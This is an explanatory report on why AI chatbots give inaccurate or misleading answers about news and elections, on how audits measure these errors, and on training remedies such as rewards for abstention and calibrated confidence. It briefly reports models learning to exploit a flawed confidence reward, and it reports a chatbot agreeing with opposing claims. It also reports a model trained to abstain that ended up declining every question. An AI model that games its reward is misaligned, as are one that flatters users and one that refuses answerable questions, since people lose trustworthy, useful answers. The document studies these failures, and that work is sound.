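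WIRED attributed these answers to the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) offers a better explanation, which is that ChatGPT probably hadn't searched the web. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

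More news pages existed by the second test, but there were already plenty on the first morning. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, a WIRED article, reports that Claude first replied that nothing of the kind had happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Neither model's training data covered the event, but Claude responded to this gap by searching. ChatGPT lacked information and answered "no", much as Perplexity did when asked about surrogacy in the Czech Republic.

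Searching costs money and slows answers, so most products decide for each question whether to search. According to CJR, companies don't disclose how they decide. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged a question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the question got less computing power and perhaps an answer from old data.

Developers also give their models different instructions about recent events. In the versions Suzgun and colleagues quote, Anthropic tells Claude that it often can't know about events after its cutoff and should say so. xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is "continuously updated", with "no strict knowledge cutoff". Suzgun and colleagues don't claim these instructions explain any difference in accuracy, since the products also differ in training and search tools.

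The Pope errors are harder to diagnose. According to RNZ (2025), the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was and got the answer Francis, and the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO got the same answer from Copilot and Gemini. Francis had died in April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him on May 8, more than two weeks before the EBU test began. Nothing in the question "Who is the Pope?" suggests a recent change, so a product might easily have answered without searching. But the testers also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material, so a search could have returned an old page from that broadcaster's site. Any links under the answers would help show which happened.

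### Did the search find the right page?

Copilot's bird flu answer failed at this step because it used a 2006 article as its source for a current vaccine trial. The news study by Suzgun and colleagues shows how often search fails in this and other ways. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top 15 articles a day from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, 2,100 in total. Each question had five options and was about a specific detail, such as a number, a place or the source of a quote. All six chatbots answered every question with web search available, giving 12,600 answers.

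The last two columns of this table come from a separate test with false premises, which covered only four of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Correct, all questions | Correct, Hindi | False premises flagged | Correct despite false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 78% | 46% |
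| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

Multiple choice makes these scores higher than they would be in ordinary use, because a model can rule out unlikely options. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both ways, and accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70 or 71% without them. The drop was 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

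Turning search off lowered the models' accuracy on the US & Canada questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's average errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 questions a day. Without search, the models still answered 51 to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, because many stories were new developments in events already covered in their training data.

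Three AI judges then sorted all 1,497 errors from the main test into eight types:

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| The model used a related page with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave it in the wrong form | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 123 | 8.2% |
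| The model linked a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 67 | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

With search switched on, most errors therefore came from not reaching the right page. The first two types account for 71.5% of errors, and misreading the right page for only 3.3%. A developer who wants to reduce these errors should look at the search before the model's reading ability. The model may still cause some of the search failures, because it often writes the query and chooses which results to use.

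The 1.8% figure for dates is probably too low. Suzgun and colleagues point out that models often confused dates while using a related page, for example by mistaking a publication date for the date of an event. The judges would have counted such errors under the second type.

The table's figures are also less certain than they look. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and in 9.4% each chose a different type, so a fixed rule decided. The first type includes both searches that found nothing and decisions not to search. The study provides little evidence about those decisions, because each question began with the day's date. Most users would leave out the date, which was a strong hint that the model needed current information.

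Some answers of the second type may not have been wrong in the ordinary sense, because the correct answer was whatever the BBC article reported, even when other sources disagreed. One question asked how many people watched Bad Bunny's performance at the Super Bowl, which the BBC put at 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, but its reply also mentioned 128.2 million, a figure based on Nielsen's audience ratings that was not among the options. Another question asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, which the BBC put at about six million. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from each season's ratings. A reviewer should therefore check whether reliable sources agree before counting a different number as an error.

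### Why answers in Hindi were worse

The chatbots got 79% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89 to 91% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that even without GPT-4o mini, the chatbots got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5 to 8% for the other services.

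The models wrote fluent Hindi, and the researchers attribute their errors to the search. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%, citing an English-language industry site, but the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

Reliance on English pages can't fully explain the gap, because English Wikipedia was also among the most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, where accuracy was about 90%. Search engines may have poorer coverage of Hindi pages or have trouble matching different spellings of Indian names, but the study could not test either idea. BBC Hindi also publishes more stories about local events, transport and education, topics the chatbots did worse on in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close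 it.

The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone in India might get more Hindi pages and better answers. Repeating the test from India would show how much of the gap comes from the server's location.

### Did the answer follow the page?

In 8.2% of the errors, the model found evidence but replaced it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. This accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of each other model's. Some models changed a figure in an article to a more familiar one. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, but a model answered with the usual figure of 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles). The model's answer was arguably more accurate than the BBC's, but it didn't match the expected option.

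A model can also infer an answer when it should have kept searching. Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a town councillor in British Columbia learned that his wife had survived a school shooting. The BBC reported that it was after 5 p.m., but Gemini calculated 3:30 p.m. after finding that students and staff left the school more than two hours after the shooting began. A reviewer can spot this error by looking for an inference where the model should have cited a source.

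### Questions with a false premise

Users often get a detail wrong in their questions. To test how four chatbots handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in questions from four days of US & Canada news and added a sixth option, such as "None of the above". An answer counted as correct if it rejected the false premise or recovered the true facts. The chatbots had scored 88 to 96% on the ordinary questions from those days, but scored 19 to 70% on the altered ones, where guessing would have scored about 17%.

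In one case, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had died at 84, but the altered question said that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's full name without mentioning that he was alive. The name was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the name would have missed the problem.

Noticing a false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the true facts anyway. A warning is useful even when the answer is wrong, because it gives the user a reason to check. The researchers counted any unflagged premise as accepted. By that count, GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20%.

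These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers wrote the test questions to mislead. The test used only English, and each model got only 100 questions, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

Making models more likely to reject premises would also cause errors. In the Maduro case, the user's premise was true, but ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected it because it conflicted with what the models had learned. A model that rejected premises more readily without searching more would make that mistake more often. In both cases, the assistant needed to check the premise against a current page.

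### Limits of the news study

The BBC is easy to find online and widely trusted, so accuracy would probably be lower on stories that only smaller outlets cover. But the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, which put companies that respect those restrictions at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Claude still scored 90.4%, which suggests that most of the answers were available elsewhere.

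Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and scored highest, less than one point ahead of Grok 4. It may have found its own wording easier, so this lead means little. The researchers also found a few faulty questions, including some with two identical options, but correcting four of them hardly changed the results. No people took the test, so nobody knows how a careful reader with a search engine would have scored.

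The researchers used each company's programming interface, where search may work differently than in the consumer app. They tested GPT-5 two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so GPT-5's scores may not reflect what ChatGPT users were getting even then. All six chatbots now have successors, and companies can change a product's search without changing the model.

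## Measuring how often a deployed assistant makes these errors

To measure how often an assistant fails, a reviewer needs to run an audit by asking the product a fixed set of questions under known conditions and rating its answers against a standard written beforehand. Failure rates in audits published in 2026 range from 5.9% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in audit design, so understanding the design helps with both running an audit and interpreting someone else's.

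### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from what people actually ask. For their 2025 study, the EBU and BBC started from their audiences' most common search queries, kept the wording, and picked the 30 that had been covered by the most broadcasters. They did not look for difficult questions. Because they had to settle the list well in advance, it probably included fewer breaking stories than people ask about.

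A random sample of real questions may include very few of some kinds. The reviewer should therefore sample enough questions of each of the five kinds (settled, contested on the evidence, contested on values, unknown, and dependent on the date) and report an error rate for each. The overall rate must weight each kind by its share of real use. Suppose an assistant fails on 30% of date-dependent questions and 5% of the rest. If a tenth of real questions depend on the date, its overall rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. If half the questions in the audit depended on the date, the unweighted rate would be 17.5%.

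It also helps to ask about the same fact in several ways. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models on voting rules in ten US states. Utah requires voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Voters who have never heard of the rule will ask something broader, and in answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 mentioned the digits and 4 of those explained the check.

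### Testing what users get

The best test uses the ordinary app or website with its default settings and a new conversation for each question. A programming interface is easier to automate, but its answers can differ, partly because it may lack the consumer product's election safeguards. De la Fuente and colleagues used programming interfaces for five models and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, so they warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others. If only a programming interface is practical, testers can also put a sample of the questions to the app to see how much the answers differ.

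The EBU test used free consumer versions, but it still did not quite match what users get. Many broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites, and they lifted those blocks while they collected answers.

For each answer, the reviewer should record the date, the product and model version, the language, the user's apparent location, the full text and the links. Raters then judge the answer by the facts as they stood that day. The reviewer should also run each question several times. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once, so they call the differences between the models they tested indicative.

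### Rating the answers

A single pass-or-fail grade doesn't show a developer what to fix. In the voting study, 29% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were inadequate: 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way (the figures don't add up to 29% because of rounding). Only the outdated and wrong answers, 12% of the total, counted as able to seriously mislead a voter.

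An audit of misleading answers should give separate marks for opinion stated as fact, false balance, and missing or outdated data. The EBU toolkit's section on context has headings for missing details, missing viewpoints and irrelevant material, but none specifically for views that an answer includes but fails to rank, so the reviewer should add one.

Two people should rate each answer without seeing the other's verdict, and the audit should report how often they agreed before any discussion. Raw agreement flatters raters when a fault is rare. If two people each flagged 6% of answers at random, they would still agree on 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

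kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agreed on 95% of those answers would have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.56, which is only moderate.

Published audits often do too little to show that their ratings are reliable. The EBU's project teams checked the significant faults that journalists had flagged, but the EBU doesn't describe a similar search for faults the journalists had missed, so its rates may be slightly low. De la Fuente and colleagues had analysts rate 300 answers again, but their methodology section doesn't give the level of agreement.

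### Checking an automated judge

A model can rate thousands of answers cheaply, but small errors in its judgments can swamp a low rate:

measured rate = true rate × share of faults caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly flagged

Suppose 6% of answers have a fault, and the judge catches 90% of the faulty answers but also flags 10% of the good ones. Although the judge is right 90% of the time, the measured rate is 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 14.8%, more than double the true rate. A reviewer who has estimated both kinds of error can correct the measured rate by calculating (14.8 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 6%.

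Those estimates have to come from a large enough set of answers that people have also rated. In the voting study, a model rated all 600 answers to leading questions about false or misleading claims. Analysts checked 5% of these, or about 30, and put the model's accuracy between 92% and 100%. With a sample that small, the model could have been wrong about nearly one answer in ten even if the analysts had found no mistakes.

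### How far chance can move a rate

Another sample of questions would have given a somewhat different rate. For a rate p in n independent answers, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In the EBU study, 176 of 2,709 answers (just under 6.5%, which the EBU rounds to 6%) had a significant failure to separate opinion from fact. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.065 × 0.935 ÷ 2,709), or 0.9 percentage points, giving a range of about 5.6% to 7.4%.

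For a change between two audits, the uncertainty of both counts:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

The same fault fell from 12% of 362 answers in the BBC's first round to 3% of 237 in its second. That is a fall of 9 points, give or take 4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The formula for that margin is less reliable when counts are small, and only seven answers in the second round had the fault. A method better suited to small counts puts the second round's rate between about 1% and 6%. These ranges account only for chance, not for other differences between the rounds.

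### Why answers to the same question count for less

Both margins are too narrow because they treat every answer as independent. The EBU's 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, about 90 per question. If one question invites opinion, many of its answers will share the fault. In the voting study, five of the six models made the same error, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. They said Arizona voters have five business days to fix a signature that officials can't match, which is an older deadline. After the 2026 election, voters have five calendar days.

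Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts on one question are, from 0 (no more alike than verdicts on different questions) to 1 (identical). The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With 90 answers per question and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 5.45, and the EBU's margin grows from 0.9 to about 2.2 points. If all the answers to a question got the same verdict, the study would be only as precise as one with 30 independent answers, and its margin would be almost 9 points.

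The EBU doesn't publish ρ for opinion stated as fact. But its rates of significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% to 48% across questions, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.05 for those issues. Journalists at the same broadcaster may also have made similar judgments, which would widen the range further.

The effect on the BBC's comparison is smaller because each question had only about four answers, one from each assistant. With the same ρ, its margin of error grows from 4.0 to 4.3 points, and the fall remains clear.

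This is a strong reason for an audit to use more questions rather than collect more answers to each. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 answers to 500 questions would give a margin of about 1.6 points, better than 2,709 answers to 30. A reviewer who doesn't know ρ can have a program draw questions at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, keeping all the answers to each question and recalculating the rate for each sample. The middle 95% of those rates is a fairer range.

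### Three audits that seem to conflict

Forum AI, an American startup, announced in May 2026 that chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, logged 39 major errors in five months of the same year. Then in August, NPR reported that chatbots handled foreign propaganda surprisingly well. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* and the other two organisations' own accounts show how differently they worked:

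| | Forum AI | Full Fact | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,136 prompts on news topics, including elections | Neutral questions about claims its reporters were about to fact-check | 30 questions on 15 false stories spread by China, Iran or Russia |
| Products | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, through programming interfaces | Six chatbots, with questions entered by hand |
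| What counted as failing | Any factual error, a partisan lean, or a link to a foreign state-controlled outlet | A major error | Anything short of a clear debunking |
| Who judged | AI models adjusted to match experts | Full Fact | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks |
| Result | 90% of election answers failed | 39 errors, with no total number of answers | About three quarters of answers debunked the story |

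Forum AI's 90% figure combines three different faults: factual errors, political lean and problems with sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only for their political lean or their sources. The pass mark is also strict. A share price that is off by a few dollars counts as an error, and a long answer full of figures has more chances to contain one.

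AI judges rated the answers, although Forum AI calls them "expert-judged". Experts set the standard, and the company adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. Its launch post doesn't divide the other 14% into missed faults and false alarms. If the judges missed 14% of faulty answers and wrongly flagged 14% of sound ones, the measured error rate of about 30% across all topics would correspond to a true rate of about 22%. But ChatGPT's measured rate was only 9%, so the judges must have wrongly flagged less than 14% of its sound answers.

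The gaps between chatbots are more informative than the 90% figure. Gemini's error rate was 25%, Claude's 41% and Grok's 43%, and chance can't explain differences of that size in thousands of answers. The neutrality test also included one prompt claiming that voter ID laws protect democracy and another claiming that they threaten it, and ChatGPT agreed with both.

Forum AI has an interest in the result because it offers training data and evaluation help to AI developers, as *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation* describes. Anthropic responded to the findings by asking to review the underlying data. The 90% figure supports the claim that few election answers met all three of Forum AI's standards at once, but not the claim that 90% of them were false.

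Full Fact lists 39 errors but doesn't say how many answers it collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Some of the 39 entries cover wrong answers from several models. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Thirty-three entries date from before Full Fact published its article on the claim involved, and six from afterwards.

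The questions were hard. Each concerned a claim circulating widely enough to need a fact check, often about an image or video. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files themselves, and that the programming interface is not the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, and Full Fact had already seen models' answers become correct once its articles were online. Google's result is therefore weak evidence of what a user would have read on the first day.

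Full Fact, which is developing its own benchmark, has shown that these errors happen with new claims. Its list is a good source of test questions, but it is not evidence of how often a typical user gets a wrong answer.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures. Meta AI, for example, treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a real article in the magazine *Le Point*, and only in the sixth paragraph mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR checked only the central claims, so an answer that rejected the story but got a minor date wrong would have passed, though it would have failed Forum AI's test.

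The test asked six chatbots 30 questions each, for a total of 180 answers, so the margin of error on the "three quarters" figure is about 6 percentage points. The margin is larger if the 12 answers about each story are treated as related. Google complained that the questions were too rare to represent normal use. NewsGuard, NPR's partner in the test, sells ratings of news sites and so has an interest in showing that chatbots spread falsehoods, which makes the favourable result somewhat more convincing.

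Timing probably explains much of the difference between NPR's results and Full Fact's. The stories NPR used had been circulating for up to seven months, and NewsGuard had already investigated all of them. Full Fact asked its main questions just before publishing its own article, when a search could find less that contradicted the claim.

Error rates also depend on the type of question. In the voting study, De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in leading English questions, but 29% of their answers to ordinary voter questions fell short. The models did best on well-known stories of past election fraud. On a question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, where the claim is harder to refute with a single fact, five of the six models failed to refute it in English or Spanish. An assistant that is good at rejecting famous falsehoods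 can therefore still give voters wrong information, such as an incorrect deadline.

### Audits from the autumn of 2026

Several organisations tested chatbots on voting before the US midterm elections in November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues had found in June. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because the June study covered states chosen for their recent rule changes and disputes.

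De la Fuente and colleagues treated all of the 12% as potentially misleading, while the October study put the share that could mislead a voter at 5.9%. Error rates also varied widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Figures for sources can seem to conflict when they count different things. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from the previous autumn and winter and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In the June study, 60% of all links for ordinary voter questions went to government sites. Both figures can be true because the first counts answers, the second counts links, and "government sites" is a broader category than official state election websites.

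NewsGuard's September audit comes closest to measuring how often an assistant cites a publication without telling the reader who is behind it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The figure doesn't show how many of the answers were false or slanted, and NewsGuard sells the kind of source labels that the answers lacked.

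None of these audits scored false balance separately. The closest measure is the June study's category for replies that neither refuted nor affirmed a misleading claim. In English, 22% of replies from Meta's Muse Spark and 18% from Gemini 3.5 Flash fell into this category, compared with at most 4% for each of the other models. Each model answered only 50 such questions, so the margins of error are about 11 points. The results suggest that these two models hedge more than the others, but the difference between the two is too small to tell which hedges more.

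## Reducing the errors

The main causes of misleading answers call for different remedies, each with its own cost:

| What went wrong | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training separated a claim from its speaker or its "not" | Put both in the same sentence of the training text | Rewriting and checking the text |
| Training rewarded guesses and a confident tone | Reward calibrated confidence or "I don't know" | Fewer right answers |
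| The model relied on old data | Give it the date and make it search more often | Slower, more expensive answers |
| The search found nothing useful | Choose the sources in advance | People have to maintain the collection |
| The search found one side of a contested question | Balance the documents | False balance on settled questions |

### Rewriting the training text

A developer can rewrite an interview so that each sentence that makes a claim also names the speaker. The evidence that this helps is indirect. *Negation Neglect* showed only that a model learns a denial better when it is in the same sentence as the claim than when it is in a warning around the text.

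A whole training set is too large for people to rewrite, so a model would have to do it, and models sometimes make claims sound more certain when they paraphrase. While adding a speaker's name to a claim, the model could therefore remove a "may". Starting with the sample answers for fine-tuning is safer, because there are few enough for people to check.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

The simplest reward for abstention gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used it to train two small open models. Training compares several attempts at the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A reward for accuracy alone scores a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The three-level reward scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and below a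 right one to discourage needless abstention.

Training with the three-level reward cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had retrieved documents. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, but training for accuracy alone would have raised them to 60.3%. This gap was wider on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, training for accuracy alone gave 16.4% right answers and 83.6% wrong ones when the model had no retrieved documents. The three-level reward cut wrong answers to 16.0% but also halved right answers, to 8.2%.

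This kind of reward can also fail completely. A model that declines almost everything produces hardly any right answers to learn from, so training can leave it stuck there. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw a model with 1.7 billion parameters end up declining every training question. They replaced the usual goal with this one, which they call GracefulRL:

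(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so training pushes hardest for right answers when they are rare. Trained with this goal, the same model gave 21% right answers and abstained 58% of the time.

Arora and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. On the AIME, an American maths competition, the model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly with the boldest instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious one, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The loss was this small partly because the model could solve at most about a fifth of the problems, so nearly all the answers it withheld were wrong.

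Caution can even make a model succeed more often. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, rewarding a model for stopping safely cut losses from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. The researchers suspect that safer play leads to positions that are easier to finish.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to say how sure it is, and leave the decision to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model with 7 billion parameters give a confidence q with each answer, and scored it like this:

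reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04. A model whose chance of being right is p gets its highest average score by stating q = p. That average is p², so the model also scores higher when it is right more often.

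After this training, the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on, compared with 0.37 after training for accuracy alone. It answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21 compared with 0.46, which is better but still poor.

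A reward formula can encourage wrong answers if it penalizes misjudged confidence too heavily. If a developer doubles the penalty, an honest model earns 2p² − p on average, where p is the chance that its answer is correct. That is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves which rewards avoid this problem and shows that models can learn to exploit the others when training on ordinary datasets.

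Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried including a confidence threshold in each training prompt. The threshold hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model declined to answer too often even when guessing carried no penalty. Arora and colleagues got one model to follow five levels of caution, so the failure may have come from the older training goal or the use of exact thresholds.

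Training the model to state its confidence worked better for Wu and colleagues, and some of the benefit carried over from maths to the factual questions of SimpleQA, where calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Grok 4's error was lower, at 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe their result as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so it was still far too confident.

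A separate program can also decide when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models for accuracy alone. A small classifier then used each model's internal numbers to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. When this method answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. It did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two are close. Its main advantage is that a developer can change the threshold for each product without retraining the model, but the developer also has to run the classifier and refit it whenever the model changes.

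Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading assistants, and questions with one checkable answer. A program can't score an answer about the minimum wage that way, so these rewards do little to reduce false balance.

### When declining is worth it

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions. It can answer 700 of them with 95% accuracy and the other 300 with 40% accuracy:

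| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 785 | 215 | 0 |
| Declines the 300 hard questions | 665 | 35 | 300 |

Declining avoids 180 errors but loses 120 right answers. The harm avoided equals the benefit lost when an error does two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. If errors are more harmful than that, the assistant should decline. A wrong drug dose or voting deadline can do far more harm than a right one does good, because a person who gets no answer can still ask a pharmacist or an election office. Someone trying to remember a film title can check each suggestion in seconds, so a 40% chance of the right title is worth having. When the reader can check, the assistant can also give the answer and say that it is probably wrong.

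This calculation assumes that the assistant knows which 300 questions are hard. A simplified version of a formula from Zhang and colleagues shows what happens when it doesn't:

error rate among answers = (e − (1 − c) × d) ÷ c

Here e is the error rate when the assistant answers everything, c is the share of questions it answers, and d is the share of declined questions it would have got wrong. In the example, d is 180/300 = 0.6, and the error rate is (0.215 − 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.7 = 5%. If the assistant declined 300 questions at random, d would be 0.215, so it would lose more than 230 right answers and the error rate would stay at 21.5%.

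In Zhang and colleagues' tests, d averaged 59% with a basic confidence measure and 85% with the best of the three they compared at that stage. TruthRL's average was 84%. A developer should therefore measure d before making an assistant more cautious.

The same choice affects which current model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also has the highest net score, 67. It got 79% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. For a user who needs 90% confidence, the matching penalty is nine points per error instead of one. The same answers would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than the 0 a model would get for declining every question.

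### Giving the date and searching more often

Putting today's date and the model's cutoff date in the hidden instructions takes almost no effort. It won't correct every wrong verb tense, but it gives the model enough to work out that its information may be old.

A useful rule is for the model to search whenever the answer could have changed since its cutoff, and always before denying an event that the user mentions. The second part would have stopped ChatGPT from telling WIRED that the capture of Nicolás Maduro hadn't happened. In the news study by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply when they switched search off, but a better rule would raise accuracy by less in an ordinary product, which already searches for many questions. Each extra search also adds to the cost and may bring in an unreliable page.

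### Choosing the sources

Search helps only if it finds good pages. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. It scored the models by macro F1, which averages how reliably a model uses each of the six ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

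Models without search or extra reasoning scored about 0.1 to 0.3. The additions had very different effects:

| Addition | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.06 on average where it helped, −0.03 for one Gemini model |
| Web search | +0.50 for GPT-4o, +0.35 for GPT-4o mini, a fall for the Gemini models |
| Curated summaries, standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |
| Curated summaries on top of web search | +0.16 for GPT-4o, +0.24 for GPT-4o mini, at least +0.60 for the Gemini models |

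The Gemini models may have gained nothing from search because they hardly used it. One gave a link in only 14 answers, and the other gave none. The GPT models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers.

For the curated version, the researchers built a database of more than 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. A program gave the model the summaries most similar to the claim. When it supplied six, the right one was among them 98% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.90, the best in the study, when given nine summaries.

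Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that curated evidence improved accuracy by 233% on average, measured as the relative rise in F1 score from a very low start. More importantly, every summary in that evidence ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the rating. The result therefore does little to show that models can weigh raw evidence.

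DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. They are probably right about claims that someone has already checked. But the models that Polzak and colleagues tested often misjudged medical evidence even when given the right studies. A curated collection therefore mainly solves the problem of finding the right documents, which is separate from the problem of weighing them.

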